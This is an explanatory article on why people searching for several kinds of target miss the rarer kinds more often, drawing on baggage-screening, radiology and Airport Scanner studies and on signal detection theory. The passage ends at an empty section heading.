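# Why rare kinds of target are missed when people search for several kinds at once

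## Searching for several kinds of target

An airport baggage screener looks at the X-ray image of a bag and makes one decision, which is to stop the bag if it holds anything on a list of prohibited items, such as a gun, a knife or an explosive, and to clear it otherwise. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) cites an average inspection time of three to five seconds. Nearly all bags are harmless, and some prohibited items turn up far more often than others. People who search for several kinds of target in this way miss the rarer kinds more often than the common ones, even in experiments where half the trials contain a target.

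Psychologists classify the screener's job as visual search, which Wolfe (2025), in *Visual Search*, describes as looking for targets among distractors, meaning everything that is not a target. Nobody can fully process a whole scene at once, so people attend to some parts before others, and what they know about the target helps them choose where to look. The target template is the representation of the target that they hold in mind. It guides their attention, and they compare the objects they look at with it. Someone looking for three kinds of target may need several templates.

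The laboratory version of the job is much simpler. Fleck and Mitroff showed twenty young adults displays of 3 to 18 grey, slightly blurred photographs of objects at random angles. The observers had to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, and fruit and vegetables. They pressed one key for "present" and another for "absent", at their own pace. One display with its answer makes a trial, and no display held more than one tool. Most experiments in this field use at most one target per display, because people who have found one target often overlook the next.

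Hammers, saws and drills all counted as tools here, so the observers had a single target category, meaning one kind of thing that the experimenter asks people to find. To study several categories, an experimenter can keep the same display and two keys but ask observers to press "present" for a knife, a gun or an explosive.

Each trial can end in four ways. If a target is present, the observer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is no target, answering "absent" is a correct rejection and answering "present" is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of targets present that the observer fails to report, and the false alarm rate is the share of target-free trials on which the observer answers "present". With several categories of target, the experimenter can calculate a miss rate for each one because she knows what she put in the display. False alarms are harder to assign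 to a category. When an observer presses "present" and there is no target, the experimenter can't tell from the key press whether they thought they saw a gun or a knife, so she has to ask or have them click on the object.

### Two things called "prevalence"

Suppose that out of 100 trials, 30 contain a knife, 19 a gun, one an explosive and 50 no target. The overall prevalence, the share of trials with any target, is 50%. The category frequency, the share of trials with a target of one particular category, is 1% for explosives. As long as no display holds more than one target, the category frequencies add up to the overall prevalence. An experimenter can therefore hold the overall prevalence at 50% and still make one category as rare as she likes.

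Authors use "prevalence" for both quantities, usually adding "relative" when they mean something about categories. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* uses clearer terms, the absolute and the relative target rate. *How did I miss that?*, a study modelled on radiology, counts in a third way, by each type's share of the *targets*. In its "20/80" condition, 20% of the targets belonged to one type and 80% to the other. Targets appeared on half the trials, so the rarer type appeared on 10% of trials and the more common one on 40%. Counted by share of targets, the figure for the lone explosive in the example above is 2% instead of 1%. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check what each percentage is a percentage of.

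Outside the laboratory, both quantities tend to be low. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff gives mammography as an example in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Roughly 0.5 to 1% of examinations contain a cancer, but any particular marker of cancer can be ten times rarer. An experiment with targets on half its trials therefore poorly represents a screener's or radiologist's work, but it is useful for separating two kinds of rarity that occur together in that work.

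### The low-prevalence effect

Much of the research on rare targets has used a single category of target, in which case the two quantities are the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner started this work in visual cognition with an experiment published in 2005 as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Observers with no training in screening looked for tools in cluttered images of overlapping objects, made to have some of the ambiguity of a luggage X-ray. They missed 7% of the tools when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did.

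This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect, and other researchers have found it many times since. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the half of the observers who did the task in its ordinary form missed 10% of tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. These experiments are laborious to run because even 1,000 trials at 2% prevalence include only 20 targets, so each miss changes a person's miss rate by five percentage points.

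Targets are even rarer in real screening, with rates well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures alone do not show that rarity causes the misses, because the targets may just have been hard to see, and the same people might have missed as many if the targets had been common.

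Wolfe and his collaborators tested radiologists by adding 100 mammography cases, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal workload. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that the radiologists had consented, and that the cases were added slowly enough to leave cancer about as rare as before. They were added at a rate of one or two a week over nine months, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic. When a group of radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. The cases were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. Radiologists may have tried harder in a session that was plainly a test, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

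### Sensitivity and criterion

As targets get rarer, people miss a larger share of them but usually also make fewer false alarms. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, false alarms fell from 0.70% of target-free trials at 50% prevalence to 0.06% at 2%. This combination looks more like reluctance to say "present" than a reduced ability to recognise tools, which alone would give people no reason to make fewer false alarms.

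Signal detection theory is the standard way to pull these two things apart. It treats the evidence an observer gets from a display as a single number, which varies from trial to trial. On target-free trials the numbers form one bell curve, and on trials with a target they form a second bell curve, further up the scale. The observer picks a cut-off and says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the cut-off, the amount of evidence that the observer demands, and researchers usually measure it from the midpoint between the curves and write it *c*. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

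d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A *c* of zero means the observer has no bias toward either answer, and a positive *c* means they are reluctant to say "present".

At 50% prevalence Fleck and Mitroff's observers had a hit rate of 0.90 (they missed 10%) and a false alarm rate of 0.007. The z values are 1.28 and −2.46. So d′ = 1.28 + 2.46, or 3.7, and c = −½ (1.28 − 2.46), or 0.6. The same sums for the other two blocks give this:

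| Prevalence | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.0070 | 1.28 | −2.46 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.0022 | 0.88 | −2.85 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 0.69 | 0.0006 | 0.50 | −3.24 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

On these figures, the observers could tell tools from other things equally well throughout, and the low-prevalence effect came entirely from a stricter criterion. This result is suspiciously neat, and it rests on few false alarms. The ten observers made about seven in total in the first block, four in the second and six in the third. Twice as many in the last block would have lowered d′ to 3.5. The calculations also use group averages and assume that the two bell curves have the same width.

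There is better support for a shift in criterion when targets are very common. Wolfe reports that people then make more false alarms and miss fewer targets. He regards the criterion as an important part of the prevalence effect, "though not the whole story". Someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence for a target that is rarely there, but missing a bomb does much more harm than searching a bag needlessly.

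In medical papers, "sensitivity" normally means the hit rate, but from here on it means d′. A radiologist who becomes more cautious about reporting cancer will have a lower hit rate, but their d′ may not fall.

### When to stop looking

The two formulas use only the final key press, and a person can press "absent" without having looked at everything. Most displays give no signal that the search is complete. The point at which an observer who has found nothing gives up and answers "absent" is the quitting threshold. To explain their result, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that after a long run of correct "absent" answers, people quit sooner and sooner, until they stop before they would typically have found a target.

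Response times are consistent with people quitting their searches earlier when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The group shown a T on 10% of trials correctly answered "absent" faster than the group shown one on half. Early quitting can also look like a change of criterion in the formulas used to calculate criterion, because an observer who inspects fewer objects misses more targets but also has fewer chances to mistake another object for one.

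Early quitting is not the only process involved, however. Eye-tracking studies that Dewis and colleagues review found that people often never look directly at a rare target, which early quitting would produce, but also that when they do look at one, they are more likely to reject it than they would a common target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that forcing people to wait before they answer does not eliminate the effect.

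Fleck and Mitroff attributed the misses largely to hasty key presses. They let the other half of their observers press a key to reverse the answer they had just given, and nearly all the reversals (94.4%) were of misses. This group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools at the three levels of prevalence before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after them. So on many trials people had noticed the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence makes no difference once people can correct themselves, but ten observers are too few to establish that. Even after corrections, the miss rate more than doubled from the first level to the other two, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also argued that hasty key presses were unlikely to matter in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. That seems right, but the radiologists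 still missed more of the rare cancers.

Boredom is the newest possible cause to be studied. Dewis and colleagues interrupted observers after a quarter of the trials to ask whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and on trials with a target, minds had wandered more often in the low-prevalence group. Adding prevalence to statistical models that already included mind wandering barely improved their predictions. The researchers did not claim that mind wandering explains the whole effect. That caution is sensible, since several of the competing models fitted about equally well and the evidence on mind wandering is self-reported.

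Early quitting, habitual key presses and boredom all grow out of long runs of trials with no target, and overall prevalence determines how long those runs are. If a common target appears on every second trial, responding "absent" never becomes a habit and the task is less dull. Becker and colleagues point out that the quitting threshold applies to the whole trial, so anything that raises it might be expected to help with every kind of target. A screener who keeps finding knives should then search each bag thoroughly enough to find the one explosive as well. However, the criterion can differ between targets. An observer could demand little evidence for a knife and a lot for an explosive, so finding many common targets may not protect the rare ones.

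## How much more often rare categories are missed

People often miss rare targets even when they are searching for common ones at the same time. In the second experiment of their 2005 paper, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers search for several kinds of target at once, with a target present on about half of all trials. The observers missed 11% of the targets that appeared on 44% of trials, 25% of those that appeared on 10% of trials, and 52% of those that appeared on only 1%.

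In the paper's first experiment, where tools were the only category, observers missed 30% of them at 1% prevalence. In the second experiment, they missed 52% of targets that rare, so people did no better at finding a rare target when other kinds were common than when almost every trial was empty. The higher rate does not prove that common targets make people miss more rare ones, because looking for several kinds of target is harder than looking for one, and observers in the second experiment missed more of the common targets too. In both experiments, they missed the rarest targets between four and five times as often as the most common ones.

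Habit cannot explain the second result, because a target appeared on half the trials. Boredom alone can't explain it either, since someone whose mind has wandered should miss common and rare targets alike. Quitting early should also affect both kinds if people inspect the objects in no particular order. But if they look first at things that resemble the common targets, they will mostly miss the rare ones when they stop early.

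### What an overall miss rate hides

Suppose the observers had done 1,000 trials at the published frequencies and miss rates:

| Category | Targets shown | Miss rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (44% of trials) | 440 | 11% | 48.4 |
| Rarer (10%) | 100 | 25% | 25.0 |
| Very rare (1%) | 10 | 52% | 5.2 |
| All targets | 550 | 14% | 78.6 |

The pooled miss rate is about 14% (78.6 out of 550), close to the rate for common targets because most of the targets are common. The ten very rare targets have almost no influence on it. The pooled rate would have been 13% if the observers had found all ten and 15% if they had missed all ten. A manager who looked only at the overall score could not tell whether a team always or never caught the rarest threat.

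Averaging the three miss rates, so that each category counts equally, gives 29%, about twice the pooled figure from the same data. This average reveals the problem better than the pooled figure does, but it still obscures the 52% miss rate. Reporting a miss rate for each category would solve this, but it is hard to get enough targets to calculate one for a rare category. In 1,000 trials, a person is shown ten targets from a 1% category. If they miss five, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Measuring it to within ten percentage points takes nearly 100 such targets, and so nearly 10,000 trials.

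The published frequencies of 44%, 10% and 1% add up to 55%, not 50%. Either targets appeared on slightly more than half the trials, or one of the figures is a misprint. The discrepancy makes little difference to the example. The pooled miss rate is 13% if the middle category appeared on 5% of trials, and 15% if the common one appeared on 39%.

In 2007 Wolfe, Horowitz and four colleagues published *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, which reports a series of attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. In one of them, people searched for several categories of target that appeared at different frequencies. This did not help people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2010)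 adds that detection in this experiment fell as the targets became less frequent. It gives the frequencies as 1%, 5%, 10%, 34% and 50%. The first four add up to 50%, so the last is probably the overall prevalence and not a fifth category.

On that reading, the 2007 experiment had four categories, one more than the 2005 report describes. The frequencies in the two papers would match exactly if the 2005 paper merged the two most common categories (34% and 10%) into one of 44%, and if its figure for the next category should have been 5% instead of 10%. This is a conjecture, and matching frequencies would not prove that the data were the same. Still, it is safer to count the two reports as one finding until someone shows that they are independent.

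### Swapping which category is rare

If people miss rare explosives more often than common knives, the explosives may just be harder to recognise. Experimenters can control for this by making explosives rare for some observers and knives rare for others, then comparing how well the two groups find the same kind of object. Godwin and colleagues did this with X-ray images like those baggage screeners see.

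Their observers were 18 students who had never worked with such images. The two target categories were metal weapons (guns and knives), which look blue in the X-ray images, and improvised explosive devices, which look orange. The researchers told the observers about the colours and showed them twenty examples of each type of threat, seen from several angles. Every display contained twelve separate objects, at most one of them a target, and the observers pressed "present" or "absent" at their own pace. A tone sounded when they were wrong.

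Each person came for four sessions of about 45 minutes, and the first was practice. A session had three blocks of 160 trials. People searched only for metal weapons in one block, only for explosives in another, and for both in the third. Half the trials in every block contained a target. The three groups differed only in the mix of targets in the third block. Six people saw 72 metal weapons (45% of trials) and 8 explosives (5%), another six saw 8 metal weapons and 72 explosives, and the last six saw 40 of each (25% of trials per category).

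People made more errors and took longer when searching for both categories than when searching for one, a loss that researchers call the dual-target cost. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.8 in the mixed block, against 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for explosives alone. Neither these overall measures nor the criterion differed reliably among the groups, and people with a rare category did about as well overall as people without one.

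But when metal weapons were scored separately, people who saw them on 5% of trials missed more of them than people who saw them on 45%, and were slower to find the ones they did report. The group with equal frequencies did not differ reliably from either group. For explosives, frequency had no reliable effect on errors or response times.

Godwin and colleagues then combined speed and accuracy into one score by dividing a person's response time by their proportion of correct answers. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds and is right 90% of the time scores 1.67 seconds, while someone who takes 2 seconds and is right 75% of the time scores 2.67. If rarity makes people both slower and less accurate, this score reflects both effects and may detect a difference too small to show in either measure alone. People scored worse with rare targets than with common ones for both categories, though the result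 for explosives was only just statistically significant.

The researchers suggested that explosives had not shown the effect at first because untrained people find them difficult, which would make the scores more variable. Their data give this little support, because error rates for explosives and metal weapons did not reliably differ when people searched for one category at a time. The small size of the groups is enough to explain the result. Each person in a group with a rare category saw only 24 rare targets over the three sessions that counted, so a single miss moved their miss rate by about four percentage points. With six people in a group, one careless or unusually careful person can also shift the average a lot.

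Groups this small can reveal a large effect, and the result for metal weapons is decent evidence that rarity itself makes targets easier to miss, because every group searched for the same guns and knives. But groups this small can't show how large the effect is, and ruling out an effect on explosives would have needed many more people. The combined measure shifts the evidence in the expected direction, but the researchers turned to it after finding nothing with simpler analyses, so it deserves less weight than a test planned from the start.

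The lack of a difference in overall errors is even less informative, for the reason the pooled example illustrates. Rare targets made up only a tenth of the targets in the mixed block. Even if rarity had raised their miss rate by 20 percentage points, the overall miss rate would have risen by only two, and any improvement on the common targets would have hidden that. The criterion has the same weakness, because the researchers calculated it from the overall hit rate. If hits fall from 80% to 78% and false alarms stay the same, *c* rises by less than 0.04.

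Godwin and colleagues argue that people did not ignore the rare category, although they could have done so and still done well, since only one target in ten was rare. People still found some of the rare targets. On target-free trials in the mixed block, they also made more errors and took longer than in single-category search, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been looking for only one category. This seemed to hold whichever category was rare, but the evidence comes from comparisons of only six people.

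The effect also appears outside visual search, in a 1964 experiment by LaBerge and Tweedy that Godwin and colleagues cite. People saw one coloured rectangle at a time and pressed one button for red or blue and another for green. Red and blue together made up half the trials, but one was more common than the other. People responded faster and more accurately to the more common colour, even though both required the same button. They had only one object to look at and nothing to search through, so unequal search cannot be the only cause of the effect.

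Later researchers kept the 45% and 5% split. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes two more experiments from Godwin's group in which people looked for two different T shapes, one nine times as common as the other, among Ls. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports a graded version of the effect with more than two targets.

### Watching a display that keeps changing

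In all of these experiments, the observers decided when to stop searching each display. Lifeguards and people who watch security cameras can't do that, because a target may appear at any moment and disappear again. Louis Chan and Winnie Chan simulated such work in the laboratory for *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*. In their first experiment, which used a single target colour, people missed more targets and were slower to catch the rest when 10 appeared in a 15-minute session than when 60 did. Their second experiment used two kinds of target.

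Thirty students watched a grid of 24 coloured bars that kept rotating and changing colour. Each bar paused now and then for two seconds, occasionally at a particular green or in an upright position. These were the targets, and the students had to press one key for green and another for upright before the bar moved on. Each student did two 15-minute sessions, one with 60 green targets and 10 upright ones and the other with the numbers reversed. In both sessions, a target appeared about every 13 seconds on average, and one of the rarer kind every 90 seconds.

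The students missed more green bars in the session where green was rare, and more upright bars in the session where upright was rare. Both differences were statistically clear. This is stronger evidence than the X-ray experiment provides, because the analysis included 28 people who each searched for the same two targets at both frequencies. Two others were excluded for making too many false alarms. Upright bars were harder to spot in general, but that can't explain why people missed more of them when they were rare. People also took longer to respond to green bars when they were rare, but there was no reliable difference for upright bars. Some response time data are missing because four people missed every target of one kind in at least one condition, so there were no response times to record.

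This experiment rules out some explanations more firmly than the other experiments do. There was no "absent" key to press out of habit, and nobody could stop a search early because the session always ran for 15 minutes. Green and upright targets appeared in the same session in a random order, so the students' general alertness should have been the same for both.

Chan and Chan found no change in false alarms, which they could count separately for each kind of target because each kind had its own key. If people had become readier to report whichever kind was common, they might have pressed its key wrongly more often. But until a bar began turning into a target, its colour stayed at least 45 degrees from the target green on a 360-degree colour circle, so few bars looked similar to a target, and people made only a few false alarms each. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether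 people needed more evidence before reporting the rare kind.

When Chan and Chan repeated the experiment with only 4 or 12 bars, rarity increased misses of upright bars but not of green ones. In a caption, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* attributes the result for green bars to a floor effect, meaning people missed so few of them that there was hardly any room for a difference.

Something similar may have happened in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where people looked for three kinds of lesion that appeared at different rates. The researchers found no sign that rarity increased misses, even among novices. They suggest that their result differed from that of the mixed-category experiment by Wolfe's group because their task was fairly easy, with few errors overall. This explanation is plausible but after the fact, and theirs is the only one of these experiments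 that used medical images. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people miss every rare category more often. Rarity may not increase misses when a target is hard to overlook, at least at the frequencies a laboratory can test.

### The curve from Airport Scanner

Laboratories can't practically study targets that appear very rarely. For an item that appears on 0.15% of trials to turn up 20 times, one person would have to complete about 13,000 trials, which would take some 21 hours at the pace of the X-ray experiment. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game by Kedlin in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for prohibited items, from scissors and water bottles to guns and sticks of dynamite. The Association for Psychological Science puts the amount of data at about 200 million trials and Medical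 Xpress (2013) at more than 20 million bag searches, but either is far more than any laboratory could collect.

Players searched for 78 prohibited items, 30 of which were "ultra-rare", each appearing less than 0.15% of the time. When an ultra-rare item appeared, players found it only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items with a frequency above 1%. They therefore missed ultra-rare items about nine times as often (73% against 8%). Mitroff told Medical Xpress that half of all the bags contained something prohibited, so he did not think low overall vigilance could be the cause.

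Between these two groups of items the detection rate rose with the logarithm of frequency. In a logarithmic relation, *multiplying* the frequency by some number always *adds* the same amount to the detection rate:

detection rate = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here b is the number of percentage points that people gain each time an item becomes ten times as common, and a is the detection rate at a frequency of 1%, if frequency is in per cent. To see how this works, take a = 80 and b = 40. These are invented values, but they give results close to the averages from the game if a typical ultra-rare item appeared in 0.05% of bags and a typical common one in 2%:

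| Frequency of the item | Detection rate on the invented line |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 40% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 2% | 92% |

Doubling an item's frequency adds 12 points anywhere on this line. Going from 0.05% to 0.1% takes only one extra appearance in every 2,000 bags, while going from 1% to 2% takes twenty. For an item that already appears in 2% of bags, one extra appearance in 2,000 would raise detection by less than half a point. Small differences in frequency therefore matter much more for very rare items than for common ones. The line also has no sudden drop that would separate rare items from common ones.

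A line like this can't continue forever, because detection rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. The line in the invented example reaches 0% at a frequency of 0.01% and 100% at about 3%. A fitted line describes only the range of frequencies in the game, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the detection rate for, say, a bomb that appears in one bag in ten million.

Mitroff and Biggs report an adjusted R² of .92 for their curve, which means that it accounts for about 92% of the variation in detection rates between items, after a small correction for how flexible the curve is. This is very high for behaviour outside a laboratory, partly because averaging over so many searches removes most of the chance variation in each item's score. It does not mean that anyone could predict whether a player would find the dynamite in one particular bag.

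Miss rates at frequencies of around 1% differ between the game and the laboratory. In the 2005 experiment people missed 52% of targets that appeared 1% of the time, while in the game they missed only 8% of items that appeared more often than that. The game's images may be easier, or its players more practised. People may also respond to how rare an item is compared with the others on their list. In the 2005 experiment the most common category appeared 44 times as often as the rarest. If the game's 78 items are spread across half the bags, one to a bag, the average item appears in 0.64% of all bags, so an item at 1% is more common than most. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they suggest that neither 1% nor any other frequency can be assumed safe in general.

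#### Could the rare items have been harder to see?

Mitroff and Biggs used the frequencies set by the game rather than assigning them to items at random, as they would have in an experiment. Some items surely also stood out better than others in a crowded bag, since a stick of dynamite and a pair of scissors, for example, differ in shape and size.

Differences in visibility unrelated to frequency would scatter the items above and below the curve, but an R² of .92 leaves little scatter to explain. Visibility could account for the curve itself only if items were harder to see the rarer they were, across the whole range of frequencies. The game data alone cannot rule this out, since a game designer might well make special items both rare and hard to see.

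This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when researchers swapped the frequencies in laboratory experiments, people missed more of the same metal weapons, green bars and upright bars when these were rare. But those experiments compared frequencies of 45% and 5%, or 60 targets and 10, and none tested a frequency near 0.15%. They support the direction of the curve in the game but don't confirm how steeply it falls.

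The effect of rarity may also depend on the item. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, people searched for knives and gas cans, one of which was rare. Rarity reduced detection less for knives, which come to mind more readily as prohibited items. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) point out in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* that most research on rare targets has shown them in full view. That research therefore offers little guidance on items that are both rare and half hidden.

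Unfamiliarity is another possible explanation, and it is harder to rule out. A player meets an item with a frequency of 0.15% about once in every 670 bags, and may never have learned what it looks like. Such a player would not recognise the item even when looking straight at it, and expecting it more often would not help. Unfamiliarity could account for a good part of the 73% in the game. It is a poor explanation of the misses by Godwin's observers, who had studied examples of both categories before they began, or by Chan and Chan's students, who had practised finding both kinds of target.

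#### Players and screeners

Airport Scanner probably encourages players to neglect the rarest items. Thirty items that each appear in less than 0.15% of bags can together account for at most 4.5% of bags, or 9% of those with something prohibited in them (again assuming one item in each), so a player who ignored all thirty would still have a respectable score. People play the game for fun on a small screen, and nothing happens if they let a bomb through, but carelessness cannot explain the curve. A careless player should miss scissors as well as dynamite, and these players found 92% of the more common items.

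Professional screeners are trained on prohibited items and have much stronger reasons than the game's players to care about explosives, so the 27% figure is not an estimate of how often screeners find them. Their job is harder in one respect, though, because almost all the bags they see are harmless, whereas half the bags in the game contained a target. Screeners have to cope with both the low overall prevalence that made Wolfe's radiologists miss more cancers in the clinic and categories that are rarer still.

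## A separate decision threshold for each category

Godwin and colleagues explained their results by proposing that people hold a separate criterion for each category and raise it for the categories they rarely see. They borrowed the idea from Miller and Bauer, who proposed in 1981 that people respond to a target once the evidence for it reaches a criterion. A higher criterion takes longer to reach, so people should be slower to find rare targets and more likely to miss them. Godwin and colleagues added the quitting threshold to this account. For example, someone might need one second to be sure enough of a knife and two seconds to be sure enough of an explosive. If they give up on a display after a second and a half, they will report the knife and miss the explosive, even if they were looking straight at it and were not in a hurry.

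The proposal fits the slower responses to rare metal weapons in the X-ray experiment and to the rarer colour in LaBerge and Tweedy's 1964 experiment.

### What unequal frequencies rule out

Godwin and colleagues kept overall prevalence at 50% and mixed common and rare targets in the same block, so observers couldn't know in advance which kind a display held. A habit of pressing "absent", or anything else that depends only on overall prevalence, should therefore affect both kinds equally, so it can't explain why people miss more of whichever category is rare.

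That leaves processes that treat the categories differently, such as a stricter criterion for rare targets or a tendency to look first at items that resemble the common ones. LaBerge and Tweedy's result suggests that the criterion plays some part, but their task involved no search, so it can't show how large that part is in a crowded display.

If people demand more evidence for explosives when explosives are rare, they should also mistake fewer harmless objects for explosives. These experiments were poorly suited to testing that prediction, because Godwin and colleagues couldn't assign false alarms to a category, and Chan and Chan, who could, recorded too few.

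It is also unclear how well people can keep several criteria apart. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, Son, Park and Hyun (2016) had people switch between two search tasks. One task had a target on 10%, 50% or 90% of its trials, and the other always had one on half. The target frequency in the first task affected performance in the second only if the items in the two tasks looked alike. *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction* uses the term *criterion attraction* for a similar pattern in studies by Gorea and Sagi. When they mixed different conditions together, people's criteria for those conditions moved closer, sometimes until they seemed to merge. Whether criteria ever fully merge is disputed, and *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* describes later criticism of the claim that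 they do.

If criteria also shift toward each other within one search, a rare category that looks like a common one should be missed somewhat less often, because the common category's lenient criterion will make the rare one's more lenient too. This might help people find a rare type of knife, but probably not explosives, at least in Godwin's images, where explosives differed in colour from the metal weapons.

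### The best threshold for a rare category

Signal detection theory shows exactly how much stricter a person should be about a rare category if their only goal is to make as few errors as possible.

Treat one category as a separate yes-or-no question, with its own pair of bell curves. Centre the curve for displays without a target of that category on 0 and the curve for displays with one on d′, each with a standard deviation of 1, and call the observer's cut-off λ. Let p be the category frequency and V the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x, the observer misses a share Φ(λ − d′) of the targets and makes false alarms on a share 1 − Φ(λ) of the other displays. Counting a false alarm as one unit, the average cost per display is

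cost = pV·Φ(λ − d′) + (1 − p)·[1 − Φ(λ)]

Raising λ a little increases the first term, because there are more misses, and reduces the second, because there are fewer false alarms. At the best threshold the two changes cancel out. Each change is proportional to the height of the corresponding bell curve at the threshold, which gives, with φ for the height,

pV·φ(λ − d′) = (1 − p)·φ(λ)

Since φ(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), the ratio φ(λ − d′)/φ(λ) equals e^(λd′ − d′²/2). Setting this equal to (1 − p)/(pV) and taking logarithms gives

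λ = d′/2 + (1/d′)·ln[(1 − p)/(pV)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves. The second is *c*, the threshold's distance from that midpoint. If a target is present half the time and both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero, so the best *c* is also zero, which agrees with *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*.

Here are some results for a d′ of 3:

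| Category frequency (p) | Relative cost of a miss (V) | Best threshold (λ) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1 | 1.72 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.23 | 22% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |

In the first three rows, the observer recognises every category equally well but still misses the rarest five times as often as the most common, purely by minimising errors. The miss rates closely resemble the 11%, 25% and 52% from the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, but this isn't evidence for the model, because the d′ of 3 was chosen rather than estimated from their data. The result depends heavily on d′. At a frequency of 1%, the best observer would miss 90% of targets with a d′ of 2 and 20% with a d′ of 4.

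The formula also leaves out the search itself, assuming that observers never quit early or overlook an object. And it counts a mistaken report of an explosive as an error even when the bag contains a knife, whereas an observer with a single "present" key would score a hit. With a single key, if half the displays contain some target, false alarms can occur only on the other half, so 0.5 should replace 1 − p. The best observer then misses about 42% of the rarest targets instead of 51%. The overall pattern is the same, but the exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously.

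The last row shows what happens when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This exactly offsets the rarity of the target, so the best threshold returns to the midpoint. Over 10,000 displays, 100 of them with a target, the observer now misses 7 targets instead of 51, but makes about 660 false alarms instead of 12. This is a better result overall because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. However, false alarms add up across categories. If they were independent, a screener who used this threshold for ten categories would stop about half of all harmless bags.

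Whether a strict criterion for rare targets is a mistake depends on how bad one considers a miss to be compared with a false alarm. Observers in Godwin's study heard the same tone after every error, which gave them little reason to treat a missed explosive as worse than a false alarm.

### How much stricter people become

The formula describes an ideal observer who knows p and V. The best evidence on real observers comes from experiments that varied overall prevalence. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a medium prevalence (40–60%) and a low one (1–30%, mostly 2–5%).

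They measured the changes with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People set a stricter criterion when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because it is the medium-prevalence criterion minus the low-prevalence one. The effect is very large; if scores follow a bell curve, the average person at low prevalence is stricter than about 96% of people at medium prevalence. Sensitivity did not change reliably (*g* = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

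The shift grew with the gap between the two prevalence levels, by about half a unit of *g* for every ten percentage points. This suggests that people adjust their threshold according to how rare a target is, as they should under the formula, rather than using one threshold for all rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

The true shift may well be smaller than 1.80. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which is what happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely explanation. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Neither problem seems big enough to account for the whole shift.

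For rare *categories*, though, the support is indirect. The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which several targets of different frequencies shared one response key, such as Godwin's. In the experiments it included, rare targets usually came with long runs of empty displays, so some of the apparent change in criterion may come from quitting early or pressing "absent" out of habit. The meta-analysis shows that people become stricter when targets in general are rare, but not that they do so separately for each item on a list.

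The shift was also larger, by 0.97, in experiments that told people after each trial whether they were right than in experiments that gave no feedback. The interval around this figure is wide (0.08 to 1.86), and the two groups of experiments may have differed in other ways. Feedback summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication. Stronger evidence that feedback matters comes from experiments in which removing it reversed the effect.

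### When people widen a rare category instead

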